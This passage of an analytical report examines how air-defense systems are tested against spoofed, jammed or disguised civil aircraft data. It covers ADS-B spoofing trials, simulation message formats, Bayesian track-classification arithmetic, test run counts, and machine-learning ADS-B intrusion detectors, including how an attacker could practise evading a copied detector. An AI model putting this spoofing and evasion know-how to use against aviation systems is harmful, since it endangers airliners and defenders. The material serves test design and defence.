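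In another scenario, the pod transmitted the T-38's real position and seven false aircraft spaced two nautical miles (3.7 km) apart. It could send only about eight messages a second, or one for each of the eight aircraft. A normal airliner sends at least four a second, including two for position and two for velocity, so a low message rate might expose a false aircraft. This check works only at short range, because receivers miss more genuine messages as distance increases. When the team flew away from the receivers, 31% of messages were lost at 10 nautical miles and 84% at 100. At 100 nautical miles, a genuine airliner would also seem to send less than one message a second.

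At 10 nautical miles, Burfeind and colleagues lost 84% of messages when the T-38 was flying toward the receivers and 31% when it was flying away. They suspected the pod's antenna or interference from its installation on the aircraft, so these losses are not a reliable guide to other equipment.

The team measured message loss because the main purpose of the flights was to test a way of hiding military aircraft. Burfeind (2020), in *Interoperable ADS-B Confidentiality*, proposes encrypting parts of an aircraft's ADS-B data. The aircraft would also use a temporary address for one flight, and software on the ground would restore the real address for air traffic controllers. To make this possible, the aircraft sends an encryption key split across 12 messages, and the ground station needs all of them. If each message has a probability p of being lost, the transfer fails with probability

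1 − (1 − p)¹²

At 10 nautical miles, p was about 0.307, so 98.8% of attempts would fail. Even with the least interference and a directional antenna, p was 0.161 and 88% would fail. The aircraft could repeat the key until one attempt succeeded. In the actual flights, no complete set of 12 consecutive messages arrived, mainly because the receivers stopped receiving for 0.7 seconds after about every second of operation. Burfeind concludes that the scheme is ready for use but that the key transfer needs more research.

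This kind of concealment would make the job harder for a defender without the key. A legitimate military aircraft would appear under an address with no history, much like the jet that flew from Rome to Tehran. Burfeind and colleagues also point out that neither encryption nor a digital signature would guarantee that the data are true.

### Three scenarios from 2011

An earlier Air Force project considered attacks on military operations and homeland defense, but only on paper. McCallie (2011), in *Exploring Potential ADS-B Vulnerabilities in the FAA's NextGen Air Transportation System*, a graduate project at the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes three scenarios:

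- **Spying on fighters:** two foreign agents near a Florida air base record the addresses of F-35s, and colleagues use hacked FAA data to reconstruct the pilots' practice dogfights.
- **Counting an enemy's aircraft:** an observer uses transponder signals and radio calls to follow a military operation, as a Dutch radio enthusiast had done during the 2011 attacks on Libya.
- **Disrupting airports:** in late 2025, terrorists park minivans with transmitters near five East Coast airports and inject false aircraft into the approach paths.

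The first two scenarios are about eavesdropping on genuine data. The airport scenario involves false aircraft, but the victims are pilots and air traffic controllers. In these scenarios, an air-defense crew never has to decide whether to fire on a false or disguised aircraft.

McCallie considers injecting messages into a ground station the hardest of the attacks examined, because the station's software can compare the false messages with other data. McCallie still recommends detailed security tests of ADS-B for military operations, covering peacetime and wartime flights. Eight years later, the R-2508 flights tested part of the problem, but without an air defense.

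McCallie also reports that US military aircraft in Europe routinely flew with duplicate 24-bit addresses. Their transponders were not required to have fixed addresses, so people could enter the same address twice by mistake. A system that treated every duplicate address as a sign of attack would have raised false alarms about friendly aircraft.

### Limits on live transmissions

Transmitting false civil signals in open airspace may endanger real flights. Burfeind and colleagues arranged their test with air traffic control and kept all the false positions inside restricted airspace, but the radio signals traveled beyond it. Two receiver sites were in mountains south of the complex, and the team measured reception at distances of up to 150 nautical miles (278 km).

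The website Flightradar24 also showed one of the false aircraft in positions the team had not transmitted. When the site misses an aircraft's messages, its software estimates where the aircraft has gone. In the test with eight aircraft, it showed the false aircraft still flying east over the town of Barstow after the T-38 and the others had turned west. The team could not control how other people's software used the positions it transmitted.

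GNSS interference is even harder to confine, because it can reach airliners hundreds of kilometers away. The US military coordinates interference tests with the FAA, which warns pilots in advance. Failed coordination can lead to incidents like the false collision warnings over Washington in March 2025, which the FAA reportedly traced to a counter-drone system.

US law prohibits willful interference with authorized radio communications, but it does not forbid all military testing of this kind. Federal agencies get permission to use frequencies through their own system. A military tester can seek that permission and the FAA's agreement, and is more likely to get both for a remote range than for the airspace around a busy airport. But a remote range has few or no airliners to include in the test.

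These legal limits apply only to transmitting. Testers can send false messages to a receiver through a cable, as Costin and Francillon did in 2012. An air-defense unit could also record real airliners, without interfering with them, near a large airport or in a region where GNSS spoofing already corrupts their positions. The Army used a real signal environment in one recent test, when it flew Apache helicopters near Los Angeles to see how a new radar warning receiver coped with the city's many radio signals, according to DOT&E. The limits therefore do not explain why public test summaries omit civil traffic.

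### Classified, left to exercises, or not done

Secrecy is the simplest explanation. If a system cannot recognize a false airliner, publishing that fact would show an enemy how to get past it. DOT&E's effectiveness findings for IBCS, Aegis, LTAMDS and the IFPC launcher are all in classified reports. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* reports that its evaluation of an earlier IBCS test, completed in October 2022, was also classified. For the wider missile-defense system, DOT&E promised further details in a classified report due in February 2026.

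But DOT&E can name a test condition in a public summary without revealing the result. It has publicly recommended testing the Army's new Precision Strike Missile under GPS jamming, and it reports that LTAMDS faced electronic attack. It also mentioned civil flight plans in its public entry on NORAD's older system. It could therefore also have mentioned civil traffic or false identities.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a particular system has faced false civil data in a test. Suppose also that a public summary would mention such a test one time in five. If the summary contains no mention, the probability that the test took place becomes

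(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

Six summaries do not mention false civil data, but this has lowered the estimate only from 50% to 44%. One office published all six under similar classification rules, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence.

The military may use false civil data mainly in exercises. Organizers can add false aircraft to a simulated air picture cheaply, and they have no duty to publish what happened. Some exercises also collect the data needed to check the results. According to McCallie, aircraft and ground units at Red Flag, a large Air Force exercise, carry sensors and receivers so that organizers can reconstruct events afterwards. But exercises are mainly for training crews, and organizers may not repeat a situation enough times to measure how often a system makes a mistake. Problems found in exercises can also go unfixed. The Defense Science Board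 found that exercises had revealed Patriot's IFF problem, but it was still unsolved when the war began.

Official accounts of tests and operations are often too vague to help. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) describes a successful IBCS test in October 2025 in a "contested environment". That phrase can mean jamming or cyberattack and does not imply that airliners were present. DOT&E counts the 12-day war between Iran and Israel as showing that missile defenses can sustain wartime operations. A war provides real data, but testers cannot repeat it with one condition changed.

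The third possibility is that nobody has tested the systems this way, though the evidence for this is strongest for particular tests. The live flying in 2023 was uncontested, so it almost certainly included no deliberate GNSS interference or false ADS-B messages. The IFPC launcher's effectiveness findings rested on two firings, too few to measure how often it would misidentify an airliner. A separate classified test remains possible.

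Most likely, some classified tests or exercises include false civil aircraft, but no rule requires every air-defense system to be tested against them. This is an inference from the policy's general wording and from how much else the tests left out. DOT&E could resolve much of the uncertainty by stating in each public summary whether the test included civil traffic, false identities and corrupted positions, without revealing how the system performed.

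## A worked example of a test with disguised and corrupted civil traffic

This test is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented except where a source is named. An air-defense unit guards a coastal city with a busy airport. It has a primary radar, a secondary radar, an ADS-B receiver, and software that labels each track and recommends whether to fire. In each one-hour run, a simulator generates 30 airliners passing through the area, and some runs add a hostile drone heading for the city. The testers want to know whether the unit stops the drone and avoids firing on the airliners when some of the civil data are false.

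### Three layers

The simulator has to keep three kinds of information separate. The truth layer holds each aircraft's actual type, position and speed. The measurement layer holds what the unit's radars detect. The report layer holds what each transponder transmits, including the address, call sign, altitude and ADS-B position.

For an airliner in normal conditions, the positions in these layers are related as follows:

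radar position = true position + radar error

reported position = true position + GPS error

Spoofing replaces the second line with

reported position = the spoofer's false position

and jamming leaves the reported position blank. The radar position stays the same in both cases.

A simpler simulator would store one position for each aircraft and add a small random error for each sensor. Suppose the typical error in each horizontal direction is 200 meters for the radar and 50 meters for GPS. The chance that the two positions are more than r meters apart is then

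exp(−r² ÷ (2 × (200² + 50²)))

For a distance of 1 km, this is about 1 in 130,000. The unit's software would almost never have to handle a disagreement of 1 km, and would never have to handle one of 200 km, which spoofing can easily cause.

Larger random errors would not solve the problem, because independent errors would scatter the reported positions of 30 airliners in different directions, whereas a spoofer makes all the airliners it affects report the same place. The simpler simulator also cannot represent an injected aircraft, which has a reported position but no true one. If the testers give the injected aircraft a true position, the simulated radar will produce an echo that should not exist.

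The simulator also has to keep an aircraft's reported identity separate from its true type. A disguised drone has a drone's radar echo and top speed, which come from the truth layer, but transmits an airliner's address, which belongs in the report layer. A simulator that looks up the address from the true type cannot produce this combination.

### What simulation messages can carry

Large military tests often connect several simulators, so false data must also pass intact from one to another. A common way to connect them is Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS), a set of message formats defined in IEEE standard 1278.1. One kind of DIS message gives a simulated aircraft's true type, position and velocity. Another, the IFF message, describes what its transponder or interrogator is doing.

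The open-source parser *dis_rs/common/iff/parser.rs*, on docs.rs, reads IFF messages, which carry Mode 5 data in layer 3 and Mode S data in layer 4. The Mode S layer has fields for the aircraft's identification, address and altitude. These fields are separate from the aircraft's true type, so a simulated drone can transmit an airliner's address without any change to the standard.

A false position takes more work because the basic Mode S fields contain no latitude or longitude. Testers have to put the position in an extra data record attached to the message. *VR-Link API Documentation for DIS*, from the simulation software company MAK, lists indicators for five kinds of unprompted Mode S report: airborne position, airborne velocity, surface position, identification and event-driven reports. These correspond closely to ADS-B messages. The code on docs.rs stores an attached record as raw bytes,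 so a simulator that uses it needs additional software to decode the position.

The Mode 5 layer has a field for location errors. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Enum Class Mode5LocationErrors* lists two values for it, one for no errors and one for an attached record that describes the errors. The field would help testers simulate a friendly fighter with a faulty position, but not an airliner, because airliners do not use Mode 5.

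One default setting can bring back the single-position problem. For eight values, including ground speed, heading and vertical rate, the sender can either attach a data record or have the receiving simulator compute the value locally, which it would normally do from the aircraft's true motion. In the code on docs.rs, a setting of zero means "compute locally". Testers who want a spoofed airliner to report a ground speed of zero must therefore supply that speed explicitly, or the airliner will appear to report its real speed.

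An injected aircraft is the hardest case to build. If the testers create it as an ordinary simulated aircraft, every radar simulator on the network may calculate an echo for the nonexistent aircraft. They should create the transmitter, such as a van, and attach the false address and position to the van's IFF message. This works only if the simulated ADS-B receiver displays the position in the message rather than the van's position.

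The *Policy for UK enumerations for distributed simulation* explains that the numbered code lists written for DIS are now also used in other simulation frameworks, including the High Level Architecture and the Test and Training Enabling Architecture, and that NATO recognizes them as the definitive reference. But a shared format does not ensure that every simulator fills in or reads the fields. The testers can check this before the first run by sending one airliner whose reported position is 200 km from its true position. The radar echo should appear at the true position and the ADS-B symbol at the reported one. If both appear in the same place, some part of the simulation has merged the layers.

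### Nine combinations

The test combines three GNSS conditions with three hostile tactics, giving nine combinations. GNSS signals can be free of interference, jammed or spoofed. The hostile side can fly its drone undisguised, give it a false identity, or fly it undisguised while injecting a false aircraft by radio.

| | No disguise | False identity | Injected aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No interference** | Whether the unit stops an ordinary drone and spares ordinary airliners | Whether it detects a drone with an airliner's address when every reported position is correct | Whether it wastes time or missiles on an aircraft with no echo |
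| **Jamming** | Whether it can find a silent drone among airliners that report no position | Whether it trusts the drone more because the drone still reports a position | Whether it gives an injected identity to a real echo that has lost its own |
| **Spoofing** | Whether it reconnects airliners with their displaced reports | Whether it dismisses the drone's duplicate address as a side effect of spoofing | Whether it can tell an injected aircraft from a displaced airliner |

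Testing each factor alone would cover only five of these combinations, and a system could pass all five and still have a serious weakness. Suppose the software checks every civil identity against a flight plan and the aircraft's speed, and so catches the disguised drone. During jamming, it relaxes these checks to avoid flagging dozens of real airliners, and it passes that test too. A disguised drone that arrives during jamming would then get through because the checks are relaxed.

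The disguised drone can keep reporting a position under jamming if it uses inertial navigation or a receiver that resists interference. Its operators can also invent a position, as long as it is close enough to the real one to match the radar echo. The simulator should therefore let the hostile side choose what its drone reports, rather than automatically applying the civil airliners' GPS failures to it.

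For spoofing, the testers can use patterns recorded from real airliners, such as a sudden jump in position followed by slow circles. The interference should affect only some of the airliners, and its effects should sometimes outlast it. The testers should use the same flight schedules and random radar errors in all nine combinations to make them easier to compare. Then, if the unit fires at an airliner only when spoofing is present, heavier traffic or an unlucky radar error is unlikely to be the cause.

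### How the civil crews behave

The simulated airliners cannot all follow their planned routes. A crew that trusts a false position may turn the aircraft, which changes its true position and what the radar detects.

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested how 30 student pilots reacted in a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engined aircraft. Seven were beginners, 14 had a private license, and nine had a commercial license or an instructor rating. Each flew three scenarios:

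- **Naples to Fort Myers, Florida:** false distances and courses led toward the wrong airport.
- **Approach to Tampa:** in poor visibility, a false course led toward the parallel runway, and the displayed airspeed was too high.
- **Departure from Daytona Beach:** the displayed airspeed dropped to zero.

The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. Beginners averaged 52.3 seconds, and the most experienced group averaged 42.0. All of them appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The more experienced pilots were more likely to call someone on the radio when they were unsure.

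That assumption was more reasonable than it sounds, because a Cessna measures airspeed from air pressure, which GPS spoofing would not normally affect. The false airspeed in the Tampa and Daytona Beach scenarios therefore resembled an instrument fault. The simulated attacks also triggered no alarms, and no air traffic controller was available to notice that an aircraft was off course. But the simulator could not falsify the map display, so the pilots could still see their correct position, which real spoofing might have corrupted.

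The effect of experience on response time is uncertain. Durieux and colleagues report an extremely strong statistical effect (F = 221.9), but for three groups of these sizes, that would mean the response times of pilots with similar experience typically differed by only about one second, which is implausible for human reactions. The ten-second gap between the beginners and the most experienced group may be real, but it would have to be confirmed in a larger study.

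None of this measures how an airline crew would behave, because airliners have two pilots, more instruments and usually an inertial reference system. Testers should treat 47 seconds as one value to try within a wide range. If an airliner flying at 230 meters per second turns 10 degrees off its route, it drifts 1.9 km to the side in 47 seconds and 12 km in five minutes. If the civil corridor extends 5 km on each side of the route, the airliner stays inside it when the crew reacts in 47 seconds but leaves it when the crew takes five minutes.

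In most runs, the affected airliners should stay on their routes while reporting false positions, since this is what usually happens. Some crews should ask a controller for headings, and a few should turn the wrong way before they notice the problem. The crews should not all report "GPS spoofing" as soon as it begins. If the air-defense unit calls an airliner, the crew may answer late or describe a broken instrument. The hostile side should also be allowed to answer, because anyone with a suitable radio can claim to be an airline pilot.

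### How disguise and interference change the odds

Suppose that one track in 1,000 is hostile and the rest are civil. A track has valid civil data if its address matches a scheduled flight and its reported position matches the radar. By this definition, a spoofed airliner does not have valid data, even if its receiver gives the false position a good quality grade. In normal conditions, 99% of civil aircraft and 1% of hostile ones have valid data.

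Out of a million tracks, 1,000 are hostile and 999,000 are civil. The tracks with valid data include 10 hostile aircraft and 989,010 civil ones, so about 1 in 99,000 is hostile. The tracks without valid data include 990 hostile aircraft and 9,990 civil ones, or about 1 in 11. This is Bayes' rule in whole numbers:

hostile share = hostile tracks with the sign ÷ all tracks with the sign

Valid data are therefore strong evidence that a track is civil. Missing or inconsistent data warrant a closer look but are a poor reason to fire, since ten of every eleven tracks with such data are civil even without interference.

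Now suppose that hostile forces begin to use disguises, and half of their aircraft have data that look valid. The reassuring group then includes 500 hostile aircraft, about 1 in 2,000. That share is still small, but it is about 50 times larger than before, and it is among the tracks that the unit had most reason to trust.

If interference raises the share of civil aircraft without valid data from 1% to 40%, the suspicious group grows to include 399,600 civil aircraft, while the number of hostile aircraft in it stays at 990. An operator then has to check about 400 suspicious tracks to find an attacker, up from 11.

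| Condition | Hostile share with valid data | Hostile share without valid data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Half of hostile aircraft disguised | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 21 |
| 40% of civil aircraft without valid data | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Both | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 800 |

Disguise mainly makes normal civil data less reassuring, while interference mainly makes abnormal data less alarming. When both occur, an aircraft with either kind of data has close to the overall 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker, so the civil data barely help identify hostile aircraft. The unit has to rely on other evidence, such as size, speed, flight path or a call to air traffic control.

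In a war, a much larger share of tracks could be hostile. If one in ten were hostile, and both disguise and interference were present, about 8% of the tracks with valid data and 12% of those without it would be hostile. The risk would be much greater in both groups, but valid data would still do little to distinguish hostile tracks from the rest.

The calculation assumes that each aircraft's data fail independently. Real interference affects many aircraft in one area at once, so the unit might have almost no suspicious tracks for a week and then 20 within a few minutes. The testers should reproduce these bursts, because an average of 40% over a day would hide the moments when the crew is busiest.

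### Scoring

Four measures are needed because a system can improve any one of them by getting worse at another.

The testers should count any decision to fire at an airliner as a wrongful engagement, even if the simulated missile misses. They should also record the airliner's label at that moment and the data that led to that label. Otherwise they won't know whether the cause was a lost identity, a wrong radar match or a human mistake.

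A missed attacker is a hostile drone that reaches the city or releases a weapon before the unit stops it. The testers should distinguish drones that the unit mistook for civil aircraft from those it recognized as hostile but engaged too late. Faster missiles might reduce late engagements but would not prevent misidentification.

Decision delay is the time from the first radar detection to the decision to fire or hold fire. If radar detects a drone 40 km from the city flying toward it at 50 meters per second, the drone will be 28 km away after a four-minute delay. A cruise missile detected at the same distance and flying at 250 meters per second would reach the city before the decision was made.

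Referrals are tracks that the software passes to a person because it cannot classify them. A system that refers every doubtful track may make no wrongful engagements while the crew is fresh and traffic is light. But if each referral takes 90 seconds, interference that affects 20 airliners at once keeps one operator busy for half an hour.

Suppose two systems each face 150 drones in 300 runs. System A stops 147 drones and fires at three airliners. System B stops 135, fires at no airliners and refers 12 tracks an hour. A single combined score would require the testers to decide, on the government's behalf, how many stopped drones are worth an airliner full of passengers. They should instead report the four measures separately for each of the nine combinations.

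### How many runs

If the unit completes 300 independent runs without a wrongful engagement, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% per run. Let p be the chance of at least one wrongful engagement in a run. The chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If the true rate of wrongful engagements were higher than 1%, 300 runs without one would occur less than 5% of the time. The 1% figure is therefore called the upper bound with 95% confidence. When no run has a wrongful engagement, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A single wrongful engagement in the 300 runs would raise it to about 1.6%.

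Each run represents one hour, so a rate of 1% means the unit could fire at an airliner once in every 100 hours on watch, or about every four days. To show with the same confidence that this would happen less than once in a year of continuous operation, the testers would need about 26,000 clean runs. They could do that many on a computer if the software makes all the decisions, but with a human crew it would take three years of testing without a break.

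The testers could use many automated runs to look for rare software errors and fewer runs with real crews to study referrals and delay. The automated runs would not show how often the crew and the software together make a mistake, because an operator may correct a bad recommendation or overrule a good one.

All 300 runs also need to test the same condition. If the testers divide them equally among the nine combinations, each gets 33, and even with no errors, the upper bound on each combination's error rate is about 9%. Testing each combination 300 times would take 2,700 runs. If the testers use the same flight schedules for every combination, they can compare the combinations more precisely, but cannot treat all 2,700 runs as independent.

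Airliners in the same run are not independent either, because one spoofing transmitter or software fault could affect all of them. Ten runs with 30 airliners each therefore don't count as 300 independent trials. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. If every spoofed airliner in the test appears to jump to the same airport, 300 clean runs provide little evidence about a spoofer that slowly moves aircraft off course.

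Hostile aircraft need different treatment because they are rare. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 300 runs with 9,000 airliners would include about nine hostile aircraft, too few to measure how often the unit misses one. The testers can instead include a drone in half of the runs and apply the assumed real rate later, when they calculate the hostile share of each group. However, a crew that expects a drone every other hour may be more ready to fire than one on a quiet watch, so some of the crewed sessions should be long and contain no attacker.

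### Machine-learning detectors

The unit could also have a program trained to recognize false ADS-B messages. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues, 2025) describes two such programs built for air traffic control. One uses a transformer, a neural network that compares all the messages in a sequence with each other. The other uses an extended Long Short-Term Memory network (xLSTM), which reads the messages in order and updates an internal memory.

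Both networks first learned to predict the next message in genuine flights recorded by OpenSky. The researchers then trained them on labeled examples of genuine and altered flights. To create an attack, a script changed one value by a fixed amount that grew with every message:

- **Altitude:** 82 feet (25 meters) more each time
- **Ground speed:** 1.9 knots (3.5 km/h) more each time
- **Heading:** one degree more each time

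The fifth message in an altitude attack would therefore be 410 feet too high.

The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The xLSTM detector scored 98.9% on new flights with these three kinds of attack, and the transformer scored 94.3%. The xLSTM detector had a false alarm rate of 1.2% and missed 1.0% of attacks.

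These results continue a series of improvements. Ngamboé and colleagues credit Habler and Shabtai with an early detector that learned to reconstruct genuine flights and raised an alarm when it reconstructed a new flight poorly. For attacks that gradually change an aircraft's speed, published F1 scores rose from 88.6% with a detector of that type to about 94% with later designs. The new detectors reached nearly 99% on the new study's speed attack, but the comparison is approximate because that study used its own recordings and script.

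In air defense, the false alarm rate matters more than the F1 score. The researchers tested the detector on equal numbers of genuine flights and each of the three attacks, so three quarters of the examples were attacks. Suppose that only one flight in 1,000 is false and the error rates stay the same. Out of 100,000 flights, the detector would find 99 of the 100 false ones and raise about 1,200 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 13 would be correct, and the F1 score would drop to about 14%.

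Speed is another problem. The xLSTM detector took 7.26 seconds to classify a message, compared with 2.1 seconds for the transformer, although the researchers had not optimized either for speed. They note that 7.26 seconds is within the 5 to 12 seconds a rotating radar takes to update. But the detectors worked with sequences of 50 messages, and the recordings had one message every ten seconds. If a detector needs a full sequence before its first decision, it has to collect messages from an aircraft for about eight minutes.

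The scripted attacks may also have been easier to detect than a careful attacker's would be. After 50 messages, the false heading is 50 degrees off, while the reported positions still follow the aircraft's original course. A simple program could calculate the direction of travel from the positions and detect the mismatch. To move a false aircraft convincingly, an attacker would keep its position, speed and heading consistent with one another.

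The researchers did test one attack that was absent from the detectors' training data, in which the aircraft's speed dropped to zero and its position froze briefly. The xLSTM detector's F1 score fell to 91.0%, its false alarm rate tripled to 3.6%, and it missed 5.6% of cases. The transformer's F1 score fell to 83.2%. The result is encouraging for xLSTM, which still detected most of the attacks. But the new attack was also a fixed script and was not designed to evade the detector.

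A frozen position is also a poor sign of hostility, because GNSS spoofing makes some real airliners appear to stop in one place. The detector can correctly flag the data as false and still be unable to distinguish a real aircraft affected by interference from a fabricated one.

The detector could also miss a disguised drone that reports its true position, speed and heading under an airliner's address, because no script has altered the reported movements. The detector might flag the drone for flying unlike an airliner, but its training on the three attacks did not prepare it to do so. Detecting the duplicate address or the wrong type of aircraft requires information from outside the message sequence.

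An adversary can also practice. OpenSky provides flight data for research, and the published paper describes the detector's design, so an attacker could train a similar detector and try false tracks against it in private. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 5.6% chance of escaping detection. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.944²⁰ ≈ 68%

An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than this. The real detector may still catch a track that deceives the copy, especially if the defender has trained the detector on different data or combined it with radar. But the attacker needs only one track that works and can choose when to use it.

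The test should therefore include a team that tries to defeat the detector. The team could receive a copy of the detector and a fixed number of attempts, say 100, and the developers would not know its methods. The testers would then compare the detector's performance on the original scripts and on the attacks the team found. If the developers retrain the detector to stop those attacks, the testers should bring in a new team. They should also repeat the runs with jammed and spoofed airliners, because the retrained detector may be more likely to flag real airliners.
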